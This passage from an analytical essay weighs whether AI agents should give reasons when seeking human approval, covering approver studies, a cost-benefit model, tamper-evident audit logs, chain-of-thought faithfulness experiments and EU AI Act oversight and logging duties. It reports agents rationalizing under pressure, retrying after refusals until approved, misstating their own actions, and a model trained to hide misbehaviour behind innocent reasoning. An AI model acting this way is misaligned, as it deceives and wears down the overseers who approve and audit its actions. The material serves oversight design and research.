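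But the agent may not disclose the assumption. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that as a task becomes harder to complete within the rules, agents' explanations shift towards rationalization. The explanations stay fluent and plausible but reveal less about why the agent chose the action. An approver would then get the least informative reasons from the agents most likely to be breaking a rule.

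### Whether approvers can use the reason

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each. In one task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two of the items.

In the second study, people judged whether the agent's answers were right, using different summaries of its work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the summary that most emphasized the process. For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With only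 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

Close attention may not be enough either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though they caught far more defects on some than on others. The office administrator had a similar problem with revision C.

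Anthropic withholds the agent's own text, including its reasons, from its automated reviewer because that text might persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous. The reviewer does see the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the developers added both the agent's text and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Because they added both at once, the agent's reasons may not have caused the decline. The result also may not apply to human reviewers, since a language model may be easier or harder to persuade than a person.

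The experiments on answers to questions are a little more encouraging. In Kim and colleagues' study, a language model's explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about five. If agents' reasons have a similar effect, whether to require them depends on how much harm a bad approval does.

### When the requirement pays

Suppose that approving a good action is worth 1, approving a bad one costs L, and refusing is worth 0. The average value of a proposal is then:

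V = gH − (1 − g)FL

A compulsory reason changes this by:

ΔV = gΔH − (1 − g)LΔF

In the opening example, with its invented numbers, the empty reason "because they are no longer needed" (reason A) raised H from 0.80 to 0.90 and F from 0.40 to 0.55. If 80% of proposals are good:

ΔV = 0.80 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.15 × L = 0.08 − 0.03L

This is positive only if L is below 0.08/0.03, or about 2.7. If 95% of proposals are good:

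ΔV = 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.15 × L = 0.095 − 0.0075L

The limit is now about 12.7. The requirement looks better with a more reliable agent because it makes 19 good proposals for every bad one, rather than four. But deleting a few unused files does very little good, and losing the only test records for a part still in use could easily do hundreds of times as much harm.

The same formula works for other changes to the prompt. This table shows when each one pays:

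| Change | 80% of proposals good | 95% of proposals good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the empty reason (reason A) | L below 2.7 | L below 12.7 |
| Add a link to each file's archive copy (reason B) | Any L | Any L |
| Add an explanation, with the effects Kim and colleagues found | L below about 10 | L below about 45 |
| Replace a short description with connected facts, with the effects Hossain and colleagues found | L above 0.8 | L above 3.6 |

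Reasons that make people more willing to approve help when mistakes are minor, but when mistakes are serious it is more useful to give people facts that make them cautious. Companies mostly introduce approval because they fear serious mistakes, which is an argument against requiring reasons that mainly reassure. The figures from Kim and colleagues are very rough. If explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, which is consistent with their data, the limits would be about 4 and 19.

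If 95% of proposals are good, letting the agent carry out all of them without approval is worth 0.95 − 0.05L. This is the best of the three options if L is below about 4.2. Approval with the empty reason is best if L is between about 4.2 and 12.7, and approval without any reason is best if L is above 12.7.

The calculation assumes that H and F stay the same as the agent improves, which is doubtful. If approvers see a bad proposal only once in several hundred prompts, they may approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. An empty reason could then do little further harm, because approvers would already be rejecting few bad proposals.

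It also leaves out the approver's time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the connected facts. At 100 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per decision would add up to nearly half an hour.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. One interviewee kept refusing and could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. If an approver accepts 40% of bad proposals and judges each attempt afresh, an agent that makes three attempts will get a bad proposal approved 78% of the time. If giving a new reason each time raises the acceptance rate to 55%, that figure rises to 91%. A designer can prevent some of this by limiting attempts. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row.

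### Whether writing a reason improves the proposal

People sometimes think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify a decision. An AI agent that runs on a language model can use its written reasoning to choose an action if it writes that reasoning first. If it writes a reason for the approver only after choosing, the reason can't improve that choice, though a system could still make the agent reconsider when it can't find a good reason.

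Even a small improvement would matter. Suppose that 95% of proposals are good and L is 20, so that the empty reason does more harm than good. Without a reason, the average proposal is worth:

0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.40 × 20 = 0.36

With the empty reason, it is worth 0.305. To make up the difference, the requirement would have to lead the agent to make about 9% fewer bad proposals, raising the share of good ones from 95% to about 95.5%.

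Researchers could test, without any approvers, whether having to give a reason leads an agent to propose fewer bad actions. They would give the agent the same tasks with and without the requirement and have experts count the bad proposals. If the requirement didn't reduce that number, its supporters would have to justify it by its effect on the approver.

### Other ways to ask for approval

Requiring a reason every time is simple because nobody has to decide which actions deserve one. An honest agent will also sometimes reveal an assumption that no designer thought to ask about, and the reasons can serve as a record. But reading hundreds of them a day is tiring, and most will concern actions that nobody would refuse. Attackers may exploit this. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking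 summaries.

A designer could instead show only facts, such as which files the agent will delete and whether anyone can restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings when it isn't. These facts should come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used a separate program that recorded what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. In a test without human participants, the program detected 89% of 120 violations, and an approver would have had no warning of the rest. Facts about an action also don't explain why the agent chose it, so the user whose job had a similar name to someone else's would still have to notice the wrong name.

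Requiring checkable claims would keep some of the benefit of reasons. The agent could write "each file has a copy in the archive" only if software had confirmed it or the prompt linked to the copies. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a system, in which a server checks the agent's claims about an action. It warns that the display must not imply that an action is right because all the claims match. For example, the engineers may still need the original files where they are, even if the archive holds a copy of each one.

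Showing the reason only after the approver has made a first judgement would stop it from shaping that judgement. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance in the meal experiment but also led people to accept fewer correct recommendations. The delay suits a manager reviewing five payments better than a programmer reviewing 200 commands.

The remaining option is to vary the requirement with the stakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that low-risk steps may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The calculation supports this, since the best prompt depends on L. People might also be more attentive to each prompt if they saw fewer of them. Anthropic has handed most of its routine approvals to software, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems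 themselves.

It is hard to know an action's stakes in advance. Sending a file to an approved auditor looks low-stakes until someone traces where its contents came from. Users also may not want to sort actions into categories. Yan asked another group of 35 people to set rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action individually. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment.

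Designers can also make mistaken approvals less harmful. If the agent moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, the engineers lose a few minutes when they approve the wrong action. L might then be small enough for the agent to act without asking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of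 automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that tidies a company's shared drive would normally fall outside both categories.

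Article 14 doesn't require a system to give a reason for each action. A provider could comply with a display of facts or a stop button, if people can use it to oversee the system effectively. That standard may be hard to meet. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, and 86% of them still approved the dangerous one. A provider that wants to show its approvers do better will need to know how many bad proposals they refuse, because an approval rate alone doesn't show this.

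## Justifications kept as a record to be checked later

A company can keep an agent's reasons even if it never shows them to the approver. If the agent's reason for a deletion is "superseded by revision C", an auditor can later compare that reason with what happened, when nobody is waiting for her answer. An approver who is shown this reason reads it before the deletion, while someone is asking him to say yes.

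The auditor also has time to check more thoroughly. The office administrator would need 25 minutes to find revision C and compare it with the old test records, so doing the same for all 40 of a day's requests would take nearly 17 hours. An engineer who audits two of those requests needs 50 minutes, and she already knows what revision C should contain.

Polished wording may win approval for a deletion, but it won't help the agent much once an auditor looks for the archive copy and finds none. Knowing the outcome can mislead the auditor, though, because a sensible decision looks careless after a loss. She can reduce this problem by judging the reason before she learns the outcome.

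Investigators of a 2026 incident involving AI agents relied on the agents' stored messages and reasoning to work out what had happened.

### What makes a reason useful as a record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines auditability as the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during its work and afterwards. It advises developers to log the agent's inputs, the tools it used, the results and its reasoning, including any plans it rejected. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which describes reusable designs for agent software, proposes logging each action before it runs, after it runs and whenever it fails, along with the agent's reason for acting.

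A justification is most useful in such a log if:

- the agent writes it before acting
- it names the information the agent relied on
- it predicts effects that might not happen
- the log stores it unaltered, next to the record of the action

An agent that explains itself after a loss can fit its reason to whatever went wrong. The *Chenery* rule addresses a similar problem in US courts by stopping agencies from defending a decision with reasons they didn't give when they made it.

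An auditor learns more from checking the prediction "nobody will ask for this file in the next 30 days" than from checking "the drive will be tidier", which can hardly turn out false. If the agent also records how sure it is, the auditor can test many predictions together. An agent that makes 200 predictions with 95% confidence should be wrong about 10 times. If it is wrong 30 times, it is overconfident, even though most of its predictions came true.

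To make alterations visible, software can give each entry a hash, a short code that it computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Anyone who changes an old entry has to recompute every later code. If the company has already given a recent code to an outsider, the new chain won't match it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes logs of this general kind for agents, with a blockchain (a ledger copied across many computers) serving as the outsider. A matching code is evidence that nobody has altered the entry, but the entry may have been false from the start.

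### An entry for one deletion

Suppose the agent writes the following entry before it asks to delete the test records:

| Line in the entry | How an auditor tests it |
| --- | --- |
| Written at 14:02 on 6 October | Check that the drive's own history puts the deletion later |
| Delete "Bracket tests, revision B" (9 GB) | Check in the drive's history that the agent deleted this file and no others |
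| Relied on file names and last-opened dates; did not open revision B or C | Compare with the list of files the agent opened |
| Revision C replaces revision B | Open both and look for results that are missing from C |
| The archive holds an identical copy | Compare the hashes of the two files |
| Chose this file because revision C replaces it | No direct test |
| Nobody will ask for the file by 5 November (90% sure) | Search for requests and failed attempts to open it |
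| Anyone can restore it until 5 November | Restore it |

The auditor finds that revision C covers a newer version of the part and contains none of the old results, so the agent's claim that it replaces revision B is false. The line about file names shows how the agent made the mistake. She restores revision B and changes the agent's instructions to require it to open both files before it claims again that one replaces the other. If the agent had written only "no longer needed", she would have had to find the cause of the mistake some other way.

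The prediction about requests is a weak test of whether the deletion was harmless, because engineers could go a month without asking for the old results and still need them when the part fails next year.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The line about the agent's motive is the only one that can't be tested directly. If the agent really picked the file for its size, because the disk was nearly full, the stated reason is not faithful. That risk is the main objection to keeping such reasons as a record.

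Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint influenced it and look for any mention of the hint in its written reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

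Reasoning models do better but still usually fail to mention the hints they use. According to Barez and colleagues, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the hint gave 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4.

Barez and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must be soundly reasoned, include every relevant influence on the answer, and consist of steps that affected it. They doubt that written reasoning can fully meet this standard, because a language model computes many things in parallel and text presents one step after another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the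 one.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the largest of these tests, on 12 models with public weights. Hints swayed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgment and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

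| Hint | Answers swayed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You" gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It is in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
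| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the single judge's count, the models' faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The gap between the two methods is widest for the professor hint, probably because models nearly always mentioned the professor but often wrote as if they had reached the answer independently. An auditor who read the mention would still learn that the model had seen the hint, so the higher figure may be more relevant to her.

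These rates depend heavily on the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39%, another team found 59%, and Young found 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the method. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and did not check either method against human judgments. Some answers might also have changed without the hint. Each kind of hint appeared in about 6,000 runs, so if 6% of answers would have changed anyway and a third of those landed on the hinted option, about 120 of the 650 changes in the top row were unrelated to the hint.

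By a rough count of keywords, Young found that the models mentioned the hints in 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most things anyway. Either way, a company that stores only the message the approver saw will lose much of the information in the reasoning.

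In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply to Barez and colleagues that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Much of the reasoning that failed the hint test, more than half of it for some models, counted as faithful by other measures. Models given more room to write also mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false account. But if an agent doesn't mention that the disk was full, an auditor who needs that fact still lacks it, even if the omission is classed as incompleteness.

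*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without planted hints. For example, a model may answer yes to two contradictory questions and justify each answer differently. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also used hints, in more than 9,000 test cases, and concluded that models systematically underreport what influenced them.

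### False facts and false motives

If an agent records that "the archive holds an identical copy", an auditor can check whether that is true, whatever led the agent to write it. If the agent records "I chose this file because revision C replaces it", the auditor can check whether revision C replaces the file, but often can't tell whether that is why the agent chose it.

As Fok and Weld argued, this matters little for judging a single decision. It matters more if the auditor wants to know what the agent will do next, because an agent that picks the largest files will eventually pick one the company needs.

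She can learn something about the agent's motives by comparing many entries. Suppose 1,000 files fit the agent's stated rule, and it asked to delete 100 of them. If file size played no part in the choice, about 10 of the 100 should be among the largest tenth of the 1,000. If 90 are, size or something closely related to it almost certainly played a part.

The auditor can also rerun the agent on a copy of the drive after changing one fact. Barez and colleagues propose a similar test, removing or rewording a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If the agent still chooses to delete revision B when revision C doesn't exist, revision C probably wasn't the reason. But if the agent had two reasons, each sufficient by itself, removing one would change nothing even though both were real. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the drive is a copy.

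Both methods require the auditor to suspect a particular motive. Even with thousands of pages of internal documents about the US census question, judges could establish only that the stated reason was contrived.

### Getting someone to read the log

Perhaps the simplest objection is that nobody reads logs. Software can check every claim about hashes, dates and archive copies, and the *Singapore Consensus* recommends automatic alerts based on audit data. But a person still has to judge whether revision C replaces revision B, and if a company assigns nobody to do this, it gets little from the agent's reasons until something goes wrong.

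Reading a random sample is cheaper than reading everything. If a share r of the entries contain a serious error, and the auditor checks n entries at random, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of entries contain errors, checking 150 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 40 requests a day, that is about a fifth of a month's entries. If only one entry in 400 is wrong, she needs to check about 1,200, or six weeks of requests. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare errors, and she would do better to check every irreversible deletion and sample the rest. She should draw the sample from the drive's own history, because the agent may have left deletions out of its log.

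Sampling is better at keeping approvers careful. Take the manager who could skip a 15-minute call to a supplier before approving a payment. If an auditor checks a share a of all payments, including those that went well, and being caught skipping a call is as bad for the manager as four hours of work, the call is worth making when:

a × 240 minutes > 15 minutes

Auditing just over one payment in 16 is enough, as long as the auditor can tell whether the manager phoned and the manager can't predict which payments the auditor will check.

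Another objection is that agents will learn what auditors like, as government offices learned which phrases courts accept. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed bad behaviour. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. A company can avoid some of this by keeping auditors' verdicts out of training and scoring agents on whether their predictions came true. An agent could still improve its score by making trivial predictions, for example that deleting a file will free some space, so the company rather than the agent should decide what each entry must predict.

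Review also comes too late for actions that can't be undone. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the auditor can check them before the bin empties. Once a payment or an email has been sent, an audit can only prevent the next mistake. A record can't replace approval for those actions, and the case for asking a person first is strongest for them.

A record in the agent's own words could also shift blame onto the agent. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may blame a system more if it can explain its decisions, and that this obscures the responsibility of its developers. The argument is mostly theoretical and focuses on systems that make decisions about people. As a precaution, the log can also name the person who approved the action and the person who gave the agent permission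 to delete files.

### Whether to hide the record from the approver

If the approver never sees the agent's justification, it can't make him more likely to approve. He also can't cite it in his defence if a deletion he approved turns out badly, so he has more reason to check the request himself. The agent can then write the justification for the auditor, who wants detail that would tire someone with 40 requests to judge.

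But the administrator might have needed something in the hidden text to decide whether to approve. The line "did not open revision B or C" is the best warning in the sample entry, and it would be unfair to blame the administrator for missing it when only the auditor could read it.

One compromise is to show approvers the facts that software has confirmed and what the agent says it didn't check, while keeping the agent's arguments for the deletion in the log. Approvers could read those arguments after making a first judgment. If admitting gaps led to refusals, the agent might learn to admit fewer, but an auditor can compare what it admits with the list of files it opened.

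Experimenters could test this by showing some approvers the full entry, some only the facts and gaps, and some neither. The compromise is worthwhile if showing only the facts and gaps reduces acceptance of wrong requests (F) more than showing the full entry does, without greatly reducing acceptance of right ones (H).

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act, sets out the duties as they now stand:

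| Article | Who | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Providers | Build systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers (organisations that use the system) | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change them. Under Article 21, providers must give an authority access to the logs if it makes a reasoned request.

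The European Union postponed these duties, along with Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

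Under Article 12, the log must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, it must include, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. None of the three articles requires the log to contain the system's reasons. A provider could therefore comply with a log that shows an agent rejected a job applicant at 14:05 but not why. Six months may also be too short for some audits, since a company might discover only the following year that it needs a record its agent has deleted.
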